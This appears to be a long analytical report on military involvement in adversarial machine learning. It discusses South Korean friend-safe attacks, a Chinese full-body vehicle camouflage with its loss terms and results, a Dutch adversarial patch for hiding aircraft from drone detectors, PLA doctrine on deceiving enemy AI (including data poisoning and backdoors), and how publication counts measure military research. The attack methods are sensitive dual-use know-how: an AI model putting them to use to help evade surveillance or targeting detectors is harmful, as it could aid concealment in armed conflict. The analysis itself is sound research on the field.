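Kwon's career shows how an author's affiliation can understate his military connections. He earned a mathematics degree at the academy in 2010 and taught there from August 2015 to January 2017. He then studied for a doctorate at KAIST until 2020, and the one-pixel paper and the paper on random wrong answers both give KAIST as his affiliation. He returned to the academy in February 2020 and became head of the AI and data science department in December 2022, a tenured professor in October 2023 and managing director of the AI research centre in March 2025.

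The academy's link to both papers is Yongchul Kim of its electrical engineering department. According to Kwon and colleagues, Kwon designed the method, ran the experiments and wrote the article, Choi supervised the work from Kongju National University, and Kim revised the text and gave advice. The academy also supplied some of the 30 students and researchers who tested whether people could still recognise the altered images. It evidently took part in the research, but there is no sign that it directed the work.

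Both papers acknowledge civilian funding from South Korea's science ministry, through two grants from the National Research Foundation of Korea and one from a government institute that promotes information technology. The grant numbers begin with 2016 and 2017, so the ministry probably did not commission the friend-safe attack, which first appeared at the end of 2017. Other South Korean researchers have named the arms procurement agency and the Agency for Defense Development, the state weapons laboratory, in their acknowledgements. These two papers mention neither body, which is some evidence that neither paid for them.

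### Programme or motivation?

The researchers state a battlefield purpose explicitly, but they may do so mainly for reviewers. Their paper on random wrong answers shows how they can adjust that purpose to the audience. When any wrong answer will do, an altered 7 usually becomes a 9, so an enemy might work out the true digit. The researchers therefore had the attack choose the wrong answer at random. They presented this work in October 2018 at a military communications conference in Los Angeles, under a title that began "Fooling a Neural Network in Military Environments". Two months later they published a longer version in *Symmetry*, a civilian journal. It dropped the military words from the title and added a section on hiding messages in pictures, but the text still mentions enemy vehicles and classifiers.

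The abstracts also seem to follow a formula. Those of the 2017 paper on digits and the 2023 paper on gait begin with nearly the same sentence about the strengths of neural networks, then mention adversarial examples and the usefulness of deceiving an enemy. Only the type of data differs. A professor who has to publish regularly can produce many papers this way, and each may be sound without bringing an army closer to using the method.

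Experiments in the field were often only loosely linked to real threats. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most papers on defences studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Kwon's work consists largely of attacks, and the friend-safe problem is more specific than most, since an army would have to worry about fooling its own vehicles. But the experiments used digits, clothing and small photographs, and a 100 per cent success rate on these is weak evidence of how the attacks would perform on military images.

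A more serious difficulty is the one-pixel paper's assumption that the attacker knows both classifiers. This is reasonable for the friendly classifier, since an army can test images on its own equipment as often as it likes, but it can seldom test them on the enemy's. The one-pixel search needs only the enemy model's probabilities, not its weights, but it tries 400 candidate changes in each of 100 rounds, or about 40,000 altered images for every picture.

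Kwon and colleagues defend full knowledge of the target as a "feasible and conservative" assumption, because an attacker without it can build a substitute model. The assumption is conservative for testing a defence, but it is the most favourable one possible for an army planning to use the attack. An image altered using a substitute must transfer to the enemy's model but not to the friendly one, whereas an ordinary attack only has to transfer to its target. If the two real models resemble each other more than the substitute resembles the enemy's, the attack may fail or fool both models. The 2025 black-box version does address the case of an attacker without full knowledge.

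An army may also have simpler ways to protect friendly forces. If it alters a road sign, it can tell its own vehicles where the sign is, or train its classifier to recognise the alteration. The friend-safe method would be most useful where neither is possible, for instance when allies with different software operate in the same area. But each extra model to protect adds another condition that the image must meet.

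Some of Kwon's later work deals more directly with military equipment. For *Evasion Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Helicopter Recognition Systems* (2024), Lee, Kim and colleagues, including Kwon, collected images of real attack and transport helicopters. They criticised research on adversarial examples for mostly using public data from the internet and rarely using data from real military settings, which is also true of the friend-safe papers. Their attack, which does not try to spare a friendly classifier, succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time on average, and 90.1 per cent when ε, the size of the change, was 0.4. If ε is a share of the brightness range, as it usually is, a change of 0.4 is larger than the visible change of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues made to digits, although Lee and colleagues say the altered images look normal.

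Kwon's papers for Korean readers are more openly military. They include a 2024 system for telling friend from foe in guarded border areas and a 2025 classifier of North Korean missiles. These papers show a lasting interest in military image recognition at the academy, where Kwon's present post gives him some influence over what is studied. They do not show that the South Korean army has adopted the friend-safe attack. In 2020, Kwon and Choi received a Korean patent for a device that generates adversarial examples. Patents ordinarily make an invention public, so a patent would be an odd choice if the army meant to surprise an enemy with the method.

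Students at another South Korean military college also work on adversarial examples. Park, Lee and Cho (2025), in *A Study of Integrating Multiple Imperceptible Region Detection Techniques*, combined several ways of finding the parts of an image where people are least likely to notice a change. Cho is a professor at Korea National Defense University, and his two co-authors were master's students there. Such research trains officers and officials in a subject they may need, even if no one uses the results.

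A weapons programme is more likely to be found at the Agency for Defense Development. Kim, Hyun and colleagues (2021) studied attacks on infrared object detectors in *Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning-Based Infrared Object Detection*, and four of the five researchers belonged to the agency's missile institute. Many missiles find their targets by infrared. The institute may have wanted to protect its own detectors or to defeat an enemy's, but this work is much easier to connect with a weapon than research on altered digits that friendly classifiers still read correctly.

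## Camouflage against object detectors in Chinese and Dutch defence research

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at defence institutions in the Netherlands and China published methods of hiding aircraft and vehicles from object detectors. An army has more reason to hide these than to disguise handwritten digits, as in Kwon's early experiments. The Dutch researchers designed a patch to lay on top of an aircraft and said they intended it for military use, while the Chinese researchers designed a texture for the whole body of a vehicle and wrote only about ordinary cars.

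### A texture for the whole car

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, developed the Chinese method, the Full-coverage Camouflage Attack, because earlier camouflage worked from too few directions. A patch on the bonnet, for example, does not work against a camera behind the car. Other researchers had painted only the roof, bonnet and doors, or had covered the car by repeating one small pattern. Wang and colleagues compute a texture for the entire body except the glass, tyres and lights. They published the method at the 2022 conference of the AAAI, an academic association for AI.

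The attackers use images from CARLA, an open-source simulator for research on self-driving cars. A program cuts the car out of each simulated scene, and a renderer replaces it with the same car in a new texture, seen from the same camera position. The resulting image is fed to YOLO-V3, an object detector whose weights the attackers know. Gradients can pass back through the renderer to the car's texture, so the attackers can adjust it directly. They repeat the process over 12,500 images.

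The algorithm tries to make this total as small as possible:

total = 0.05 × overlap + objectness + 0.5 × car + roughness

Overlap is the area shared by the detector's box and the box marking the car's true position, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's is 20 pixels too far to one side, they share 4,000 of the 6,000 pixels they cover, an overlap of 0.67. At 40 pixels, the overlap is 0.43. In the experiments, a detection counted as correct only if its overlap was at least 0.5, so the attack could succeed by displacing the box as well as by removing it.

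Objectness is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object, and "car" is the probability it gives to the car class. Roughness is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low gives a smoother texture, which should look more natural and survive printing better.

Wang and colleagues also ran the attack with only some of these terms. When they reduced only overlap and roughness, the attack succeeded against the detector YOLO-V5 90.96 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the full attack (87.67 per cent). Against Faster R-CNN, which has a very different design, it succeeded only 55.84 per cent of the time, compared with 72.11 per cent for the full attack. The full attack is therefore most useful when the attacker doesn't know which detector the other side has. Leaving out the roughness term raised the success rates by less than 1.5 percentage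 points, so making the texture smoother barely weakened the attack.

### Results in simulation and on a toy car

Wang and colleagues tested the texture on 3,000 other simulated images, using four detectors that had not been used to make it. They then printed the texture on a colour laser printer, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone, from eight directions, at three distances and in three settings. The table shows how often each detector correctly found the car, in per cent.

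| Detector | Simulated car, plain | Simulated car, camouflaged | Toy car, plain | Toy car, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V5 | 92.07 | 32.07 | 100 | 65.28 |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.04 | 34.00 | 88.89 | 24.31 |
| SSD | 81.54 | 28.67 | 78.47 | 29.17 |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.24 | 30.80 | 96.53 | 29.17 |

The drop from 92.07 to 32.07 per cent for YOLO-V5 was much larger than earlier methods achieved. The best of them, which Wang and colleagues extended to the whole car to make the comparison fair, left YOLO-V5 at 60.52 per cent. However, YOLO-V5, the newest of the four detectors, still found the camouflaged toy car in 94 of the 144 photographs, although belonging to the same family as YOLO-V3 might have made it the easiest to fool.

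The test conditions were also easier for the attacker than a battlefield would be. The tests of distance and angle never placed the camera more than 50 degrees above the horizontal, so they do not cover a drone filming from directly overhead. At middle distances, the success rate against YOLO-V5 fell to 68.6 per cent when the camera was on one side. All the detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of photographs of everyday things, whereas a military detector would probably be trained on aerial pictures of military vehicles.

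Four of the eight researchers later made a similar criticism. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), Wang, Yao and colleagues reviewed 69 papers on physical attacks, including their own. They described tests of vehicle camouflage on small model cars as "far away from a realistic attack on the vehicle".

### Military employers and civilian wording

The 2021 paper has eight authors, seven of whom list the Defense Innovation Institute of the Chinese Academy of Military Science as their employer. Three of the seven give e-mail addresses at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces. The eighth, Donghua Wang, lists only Zhejiang University. In the 2022 survey he lists both Zhejiang and the institute, so the 2021 paper may understate his connection with the military.

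Nothing else in the paper explicitly indicates military involvement. Wang and colleagues say they chose cars because real-time vehicle surveillance is common in daily life, and they mention no military vehicles. They acknowledge three grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main civilian funder of basic research, and one from a scheme for postgraduates in Hunan province. The defence university is in Hunan, while Zhejiang University and the academy are not, so the Hunan grant probably supported one of the defence university's students.

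The foundation funds so much of Chinese science that its support does not show whether research is civilian or military. *RAUCA* (2024), which presents another vehicle camouflage, also acknowledges support from the foundation and from provincial and city programmes in Guangdong and Shenzhen. The paper warns that attackers could use its method against self-driving cars, and recommends training detectors on the camouflage to defend against this.

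### Newer camouflage

Chinese universities have since produced much similar work, and researchers' stated purposes often do not match their employers. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to hide people from drones. They write that shielding personnel from automatic detection is important "in military scenarios", and their algorithm draws the pattern towards military colours such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. Yet none of the nine authors lists a defence employer. They work at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, a state laboratory for vehicle safety and a vocational college, and they acknowledge no sponsor. Because a stated purpose is weaker evidence of military involvement than an affiliation, the case for such involvement is weaker here than for the paper from the Academy of Military Science.

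The clothing worked much better against some detectors than against others. A pattern that Yan and colleagues computed to fool Faster R-CNN hid a computer-rendered person from that detector 93.02 per cent of the time, but from YOLOv3 only 40.32 per cent. A pattern computed to fool YOLOv8 hid the person from the next version, YOLOv9, 13.64 per cent of the time. The researchers also printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone. During training, their simulated camera was only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the pattern may work less well against a drone overhead.

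In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), of Sun Yat-sen University and the National University of Singapore, describe their vehicle camouflage as a threat to self-driving cars. They point out that most earlier methods, including the full-coverage attack, aim for the best average result over many simulated views. Camouflage with a good average can still fail completely from certain angles or in certain light, and a drone circling its target will soon reach such an angle. Their algorithm therefore looks for the conditions in which the camouflage does worst and improves it there. This cut the detectors' average scores by about 6 per cent more than the best rival method in both computer and physical tests.

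Transfer to other detectors is probably a bigger obstacle. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, found that the full-coverage attack still had some effect on YOLOv3 and detectors built like it, but lost most of its power against those with different designs. They had an interest in this result because they were promoting a competing method, but it agrees with what Yan and colleagues found about their own clothing. Liu and colleagues instead compute the texture against four dissimilar detectors at once. On a 1:18 scale model, it succeeded about 66 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the type of detector.

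All seven researchers work at the Research Center for Space Optical Engineering of Harbin Institute of Technology. American firms need a licence to supply the university with US technology. The researchers say their experiments simulate self-driving cars and security cameras. This is unexpected work for a space optics centre, but the centre's name does not prove a military purpose.

Civilian researchers are also aware of the military use. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), a survey about self-driving cars, describes research on attacking vehicle detectors as having "a huge impact on military applications". A Chinese engineer who studies car camouflage without mentioning armies may think the military application is too obvious to mention, or may not care about it.

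### The Dutch patch for aircraft

The Dutch study is much more explicit about its military purpose. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) set out to hide "large military assets" from surveillance drones. Seven of the 12 authors work at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation that does both civilian and defence work. Two work at a data laboratory of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, and the others at Radboud University and the University of Antwerp. According to the reference list of *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), their paper appeared in a conference volume on defence applications of AI.

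The argument for camouflage against object detectors starts with how armies sort drone footage. A detector picks out possible targets and passes them to a human operator, who confirms or rejects each one. If the detector misses an aircraft, the operator never receives that image. An army hiding an aircraft on the ground therefore needs to fool only the detector, which may not require covering the whole aircraft, as a camouflage net would.

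Adhikari and colleagues optimised their patches against YOLOv2, an older detector from the same family as the Chinese team's, trained on DOTA, a public set of aerial and satellite images. They digitally placed the patch on every aircraft in the training images, rotated it randomly because aerial images have no fixed "up", and added noise. They then adjusted the pattern to lower the highest objectness score in the image, while keeping it smooth and limited to printable colours. The random rotation gave the patches a pattern of rough circles. Each patch took about 30 hours to compute on one gaming graphics card.

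Any patch hides part of an aircraft, so the researchers compared each computed pattern with a same-sized patch of random noise. They measured average precision, which combines the share of aircraft the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent.

| Patch | Share of the aircraft's box | Score with random noise | Score with computed pattern |
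|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on top | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on top | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch hid the aircraft almost completely from the detector, but random noise of that size cut the score by nearly half. The small patch is more impressive, because noise of its size hardly affected the detector and the computed pattern lowered the score by 56 points more than noise did. On an aircraft that fits in a 30-metre square, the small patch would measure three metres by three. A patch beside the aircraft would be more convenient for a ground crew, but it worked much less well.

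In one example picture, the detector gave most fighter jets with noise patches a confidence between 0.45 and 0.78. With the computed patches, the confidence was nearly always between 0.01 and 0.04. The detector reported only objects above 0.4, so it missed all the jets. An operator who suspected a trick could lower the threshold, but would then have to sort through many false alarms.

Strong colours made the patch more effective, and when Adhikari and colleagues made the algorithm choose duller ones, the small patch lost much of its effect. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for vehicles seen from above, where textures that are easier to apply in practice hide the vehicle less well. A bright patch three metres wide is conspicuous to a person, so the Dutch method depends on nobody looking at the image. This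 is a reasonable assumption for an aircraft on an improvised airstrip, but not for a known air base that analysts check every day.

Adhikari and colleagues conclude that patches are a "realistic alternative" to traditional camouflage, but this goes further than their evidence. They had tried only one detector and had not yet printed a patch and put it on an aircraft. They expected the patch to work in the field because other teams had hidden people from detectors with printed patterns, one of which also fooled a second detector. The Chinese results give some reason for doubt. When Wang and colleagues tried each part of their attack separately, lowering objectness was the least effective against all four detectors, and the Dutch patch uses only this part to fool the detector. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams attacked different detectors and objects.

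The funding note does not indicate a military purpose. The Dutch Research Council, a civilian body, funded the work through a project called "Safe and Explainable AI", part of a programme on the responsible use of big data. The project's title partly fits, since the team was also building a tool to warn operators of possible attacks on their detector. But a search for defence funding would have missed both this paper and the Chinese one.

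In each country, defence researchers used funding from a civilian science council to work on hiding large objects from detectors. Only the Dutch team stated the military purpose, but this may have had as much to do with the audience as with secrecy. The Dutch team wrote for a defence conference and the Chinese team for a general AI conference, where reviewers might well prefer research that used cars as examples rather than tanks.

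### Chinese military writing on counter-AI

Chinese military writers are more open than the camouflage researchers. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) plans to fight an enemy that relies on AI. It summarises an article in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, that recommends attacking all three components of an enemy's AI (data, algorithms and computing power) at once.

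Attacks on data include feeding the enemy junk or corrupted examples and changing how vehicles appear to its sensors. The PLA could use coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to radar, heat and visual sensors, and could also imitate the vibration of the other vehicle's engine. Attacks on algorithms exploit a model's weak points with crafted inputs or draw it into useless searches. Attacks on computing power range from missile and cyber strikes on data centres to flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise that the enemy's computers waste time processing.

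A 2024 study by PLA researchers covers many of the same topics as the academic literature. Defense One reports that the study's list of non-destructive methods includes polluting data, inserting backdoors and using adversarial attacks to manipulate machine learning models. This is good evidence that people in the PLA regard adversarial attacks as a possible weapon. It does not show how much importance they give these attacks, since a list can include methods that nobody has tried outside a laboratory.

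The exercises that Defense One describes involve simpler tricks. At the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, one side fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as enemy artillery. Many of the targets were decoy guns and false signals imitating troops and units. The attackers gave away their positions by firing and lost more than half of their fire units. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its training, so that pilots had to learn to tell them apart.

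Decoys of this kind can be made without gradients. They fool people as well as machines, and they work against any detector the enemy has, while a computed texture may fail when the enemy changes its software. Chinese companies already sell them. One offers inflatable, full-size copies of radar vehicles with moving parts. Another sells camouflage that works against radar, infrared and visible light together, whereas a painted texture like the one Wang and colleagues designed does not hide engine heat.

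### How far the papers and the doctrine connect

The full-coverage attack would fit the PLA's scheme. It changes how a vehicle looks to a camera, which Chinese writers count as an attack on data, and it does so by exploiting a weakness in the algorithm. The authors work at an institute of the Academy of Military Science, which makes a connection more likely. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that reforms directed the academy to combine new technologies with new ways of fighting. The institute therefore probably studied vehicle camouflage at least partly for military use.

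The researchers also knew about the military use by 2022 at the latest. In their survey, Wang and colleagues discuss the Dutch patch and remark that attacks on drone surveillance are attracting growing military attention. They treat this as a development in the field and do not say that they are working on it themselves.

The 2021 paper came out before the PLA study that lists adversarial attacks, so it cannot have been a response to that study. It may have influenced later military thinking, or both may have drawn on the same open international literature. Defense One mentions no exercise with computed camouflage, no unit that has it and no company that sells it.

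Two employees of the Dutch defence ministry helped to write a paper that openly proposes hiding military aircraft with patches, but the paper is not evidence that Dutch jets carry them. The Chinese paper has more authors with military employers but a weaker link to military equipment, so it is not stronger evidence of what the PLA has in service. China's better-known doctrine on deception is not a reason to judge the Chinese paper more severely, because it is evidence of what the PLA wants and not of what this team built.

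### Chinese experts' doubts

The experts Bresnick studied were far less confident than the doctrine's language suggests. He read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and analysed the 59 that discuss obstacles. Of these, 20 came from people at PLA institutions and 16 from the defence industry. The most common affiliation was the National University of Defense Technology, whose e-mail addresses appear on the 2021 camouflage paper.

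Several of these writers feared that China's own systems were open to the attacks that the PLA hopes to use on others. They warned that neural networks trained on too little data are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that an enemy could contaminate the data. Some also worried that false targets and camouflage could deceive Chinese sensors. An institute that shared these worries in 2021 would have had a good defensive reason to test how badly a painted car could mislead a detector.

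Their complaints about data may also help explain the toy cars. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and the writers doubted that exercises could supply realistic training data. One group noted that some military records exist only on paper. Researchers who cannot get images of military vehicles, or may not publish them, can still use a free driving simulator and a public collection of photographs. The Chinese paper may therefore have used civilian material because it was available rather than to hide the work's purpose, though there is no direct evidence either way.

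Bresnick cautions that many of the articles' authors have no link with the PLA and may not know about its newest systems, and that those who do know would be unlikely to write about them. Open criticism of the armed forces can damage a career in China, so he counted recommendations for improvement as indirect admissions of weakness. This is sensible, but it may overstate the authors' concern, since researchers everywhere recommend more research. The articles are also at least four years old.

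Procurement documents are more recent and show what the PLA was prepared to pay for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), another CSET report, examines more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One is for better target recognition and the "de-camouflaging of camouflaged personnel". Others are for algorithms that combine images from several kinds of sensor, which would make a texture designed for ordinary cameras less useful to an enemy. The request about camouflage fits the fear that China's sensors are easy to deceive, but does not specify whether the camouflage is ordinary cloth or a computed pattern.

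A request also shows only what a buyer wanted, not whether anyone delivered it. Most of the requests Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments more than for equipping whole units. The documents are no longer online, and their report does not cite them individually because they are sensitive. Readers who want to check the wording of the camouflage request have to ask CSET for the source.

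## What publication counts show and miss

A few dozen papers from the United States, South Korea, China and the Netherlands show that armed forces take part in research on fooling classifiers, but not how large their part is, because the papers were not chosen at random and there are others like them. For instance, Adhikari and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on patches that made a classifier label a military ship as civilian. Measuring how much of the field is military requires counting thousands of papers, and the result depends heavily on what one decides to count.

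### The field by country and organisation

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) shares a database of scholarly articles with CSET, the Georgetown centre that studied Chinese military AI. ETO has counted the English-language articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024. The last column of the table covers only the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Articles in the most-cited tenth |
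|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 27% | 105% | 25.9 | 1,084 |
| United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% | 43.3 | 854 |
| India | 3,848 | 12% | 395% | 11.7 | 181 |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4% | 23% | 35.0 | 218 |
| South Korea | 930 | 3% | 64% | 25.5 | 102 |

Judging from China's share, the total is roughly 33,000 articles. ETO lists ten countries, ending with Singapore at 641 articles, and the Netherlands is not among them. ETO counts an article with authors in two countries once for each country, so the shares overlap.

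China leads in the number of articles, but the United States leads in total citations, with about 263,000 against 233,000. Chinese output doubled over the period while American output fell slightly, so the average American article is older and has had more time to be cited, which probably explains part of the American lead.

China's lead in articles appears to be fairly new. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used an earlier version of CSET's data, which groups papers that cite one another into clusters. They found three clusters on making models robust, with 6,154 papers in all. The largest was almost entirely about adversarial examples. The three clusters contained hardly any papers from before 2014 and began to grow quickly around 2017. American papers still clearly outnumbered Chinese ones in 2020. The two counts use different methods,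 so they cannot be combined to find the year China overtook the United States.

Nine of the ten organisations with the most articles are Chinese. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has 545, Tsinghua University 384, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences 355 and Zhejiang University 341. The exception is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, with 282. Companies publish much less. Microsoft has the most articles among them, with 140, followed by Tencent with 128, Alibaba with 125 and IBM with 120. IBM helped build GARD's public tools, but ETO's figures don't show how many of its 120 articles DARPA funded.

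No armed force, defence ministry or military academy is among the ten organisations with the most articles. This is weak evidence that they publish little, because Wuhan University, in tenth place, has 204 articles, so a military university with 200 would not make the list.

ETO's tables have no column for military authors, and adding one from the underlying data would not be easy. According to ETO's *Documentation*, every organisation is classed as an educational institution, a company, a nonprofit, a government body or unknown. The US Army Research Laboratory would presumably be a government body, like the civilian standards institute NIST, while the Korea Military Academy could well be an educational institution, like KAIST. Finding the military authors would first require a list of military organisations.

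### Papers by Defense Department authors

Probasco and Toney (2024), of CSET, made such a list for the United States in *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations*. They started with the Defense Department's own list of laboratories, then added military academies, hospitals and other bodies named in federal law, along with variant names and abbreviations. They also included non-profit research centres that have a long-term relationship with the department, such as the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped run TrojAI.

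Probasco and Toney then searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic literature, and found 136,008 papers from 2000 to 2021 with at least one author at one of these organisations. Because the same laboratory often appeared under several names, they cleaned up the 200 most frequent names by hand. These names covered 100,158 papers, and most of their results are based on those papers.

About 31 per cent of the 100,158 papers had a co-author from outside the defence organisations. Of these 31,049 papers, 83 per cent had an academic co-author, 16 per cent had one from another government laboratory and 9 per cent had one from a company. About a quarter of all the papers therefore had both defence and university authors, like the early attack papers from Pennsylvania State University and the Army Research Laboratory. Penn State is one of the study's ten most frequent university co-authors.

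The study covers every subject on which defence employees publish. Military medical institutions produced more papers than any service except the Air Force, so a defence affiliation alone is poor evidence of work on weapons. Probasco and Toney left a detailed breakdown by subject to later research.

They also left out papers that the department had paid for but not helped to write. Authors don't report funding consistently, and OpenAlex records little of what they do report. *Government funding of published defence research* (Hesketh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2020) examines funding through a bibliometric analysis (a statistical study of publications) for the Policy Institute at King's College London, but it too covers defence research in general.

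Seokbeom Kwon of KAIST (not the Hyun Kwon of the friend-safe attack) looked for military usefulness instead of military authors or sponsors. Herald Business reports that he combined the US patent office's security reviews with records of links between patents and papers. According to *Science with military applications is cited more than civilian-only research*, a news report on the study, 14 per cent of about 600,000 papers from 1981 to 2005 came from dual-use projects. His method can pick up militarily useful research that no armed force had any part in, but it doesn't identify who did or paid for the work. The period also ends in 2005, only a year after the first papers on getting past spam filters.

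Nobody appears to have published a count of military involvement in adversarial machine learning. ETO has counted papers in the field but has not identified which have military authors. Probasco and Toney's count of military authors does not show how many work on adversarial machine learning. CSET could probably combine the two for American authors, since it maintains ETO's database and its researchers drew up the list of names used to identify military authors. Someone would have to draw up a new list for China, South Korea or the Netherlands.

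### Eight papers and three rules

The table uses eight papers from the earlier cases to show how much the count depends on the rule. It sorts them by whether any author states a defence employer, whether the acknowledgements name a defence sponsor, and whether at least one of these is true.

| Paper | Country | Defence affiliation | Defence funding | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, few-pixel attack | United States | yes | yes | yes |
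| Papernot and McDaniel, extended distillation | United States | no | yes | yes |
| Carlini and Wagner, attacks on distillation | United States | no | yes | yes |
| Kwon and colleagues, one-pixel attack | South Korea | yes | no | yes |
| Wang and colleagues, car camouflage | China | yes | no | yes |
| Adhikari and colleagues, aircraft patch | Netherlands | yes | no | yes |
| Yan and colleagues, clothing against drones | China | no | no | no |
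| Biggio and colleagues, evasion of PDF detectors | Italy and Germany | no | no | no |
| **Total** | | **4** | **3** | **6** |

Four of the eight papers count as military by affiliation, and only one of them is American. Three count as military by funding, all of them American. Only one paper meets both criteria. Depending on the criterion, the United States can look like the only country with military research of this kind or like one of four. The eight papers are not a representative sample, but a count of thousands could mislead in the same way, and the error would do the most harm in comparisons between countries.

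The black-box attack paper would count under both rules, as would the few-pixel attack paper. But none of the American papers in the table would appear in ETO's figures, because they all date from before 2019. Only the Korean, Chinese and Dutch papers with defence authors fall within ETO's period.

### Military papers that a rule leaves out

A count of affiliations leaves out university research that an armed force paid for, such as Papernot and McDaniel's extended version of distillation.

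Funding statements can miss military support. The Chinese camouflage paper by Wang and colleagues has seven military authors but lists no military funding. The institute presumably paid its researchers' salaries, but authors seldom acknowledge their employer for a salary. The same is probably true of the two Dutch authors at the Ministry of Defence. A "no" in the funding column therefore means only that the authors named no defence sponsor.

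American papers are more likely to acknowledge defence funding because the Defense Department requires its contractors to do so and funds so much university research. A worldwide count based on acknowledgements would partly measure these practices.

Accepting either sign solves most of these problems, but it still leaves out the clothing paper by Yan and colleagues, whose only sign of military involvement is its stated purpose. If an army supported that work without being named, no rule based on the printed paper would detect the support.

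### Papers that count for too much

Publication counts can also make slight military involvement look substantial. The one-pixel paper's only author from the Korea Military Academy revised the text and gave advice, but the paper counts the same as one written entirely by army officers.

Carlini and Wagner had company money as well as their Air Force grant, and Papernot and McDaniel thank the chip company Nvidia for a graphics card. If a researcher counted company support by the same rule as military support, both papers would also count as corporate research.

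One remedy is to weight each paper by the share of its authors who are military. The Chinese camouflage paper would then count for seven eighths, and the few-pixel attack, with one Army author out of six, for one sixth. The Dutch paper would count for one sixth, because two of its 12 authors work for the defence ministry. But seven others work at TNO, which does both civilian and defence research, and counting them as defence employees would raise the paper's weight to three quarters. The method also assumes that every author did the same amount of work, which is clearly false for the one-pixel paper.

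### Missing affiliations and missing languages

In the database behind ETO's tables, 21 per cent of articles have no author data, and 28 per cent of organisations have no country listed. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the tables, articles without this information still count towards a field's total but may be missing from the figures for countries and organisations. The percentages cover the whole database of more than 280 million articles, and the gaps may be smaller for a young field such as adversarial machine learning.

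A complete affiliation can also mislead. ETO relies on the employer printed in each article and does not follow authors through their careers. Donghua Wang's seven co-authors listed the military institute in the 2021 camouflage paper. Wang did not, though he listed it a year later. If he had written the 2021 paper alone, it would have counted only as a Zhejiang University article.

Papers can be hard to attribute to an organisation even when authors are open about their employer. Some of the authors Probasco and Toney found had written only "Army" or had given Wright-Patterson Air Force Base as their employer. The base employs no researchers itself but houses five organisations that do, one of which belongs to the Navy. Another 35,850 papers listed employers outside the 200 names that Probasco and Toney cleaned up.

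ETO includes an article only if it has a title or abstract in English. This should matter little for papers on the best-known attacks, which were written for international conferences, but it matters more for military research. The Chinese articles in which military experts discuss deception and its dangers appeared in Chinese journals, and Hyun Kwon's papers for Korean readers are more openly military than his papers in English, though some of these may have English abstracts. ETO also warns that it has difficulty getting data on Chinese-language publications, so its count of 8,984 articles for China is probably too low, and a larger share of the missing articles may well be military.

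The counts also depend on uncertain judgements about which articles belong to the field. ETO identifies articles with machine learning models or keyword searches, depending on the subject, and describes its counts as estimates. For a related subject, AI safety, ETO reports that about 73 per cent of the articles its model selected belonged to the subject, and that the model found about 80 per cent of the articles it should have found. Two people who judged the same 256 articles for AI safety agreed on only 75 per cent of them.

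### Civilian universities with defence ties

Many universities do defence research in only one of their buildings. The Stevens Institute of Technology, for example, runs a research centre for the Defense Department. When Probasco and Toney searched for the centre by name, they found no papers, and when they searched for the institute, they found more than 10,000. The centre's director gave them a list of about 400 that came from the centre. Counting all the institute's papers as defence research would have been wrong for about 96 per cent of them. Probasco and Toney left the institute out, and so missed the 400.

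The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory was counted as a defence institution because most of its work is for the Defense Department, although some is for NASA. TrojAI's final report therefore counts as having defence authors, but it would not if only armed forces, ministries and military academies qualified.

Seven Chinese universities, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense", have historical ties to the country's defence industry. A state agency for defence science and industry administers them, but they are not part of the armed forces. Liu and colleagues developed their vehicle camouflage at one of the seven, Harbin Institute of Technology. Counting these universities as military organisations would change the classification of their paper from civilian to military without any new evidence about the work.

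Such a list would also include much unrelated science. Probasco and Toney found that authors from these universities had written a small number of papers with US defence researchers, fewer than 25 in any year. Some dealt with cancer therapies, the solar wind or protecting the Earth from asteroids, and others with drones, sensor jamming or face recognition. Separating the two groups required looking at the papers.

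### A count by sample

Researchers can check papers for military involvement individually if the sample is small enough. Toner and Acharya estimated how many papers in their clusters were relevant by reading the titles and abstracts of a random selection. A similar check for military involvement would require reading the affiliations and acknowledgements in full and looking up the authors' other papers.

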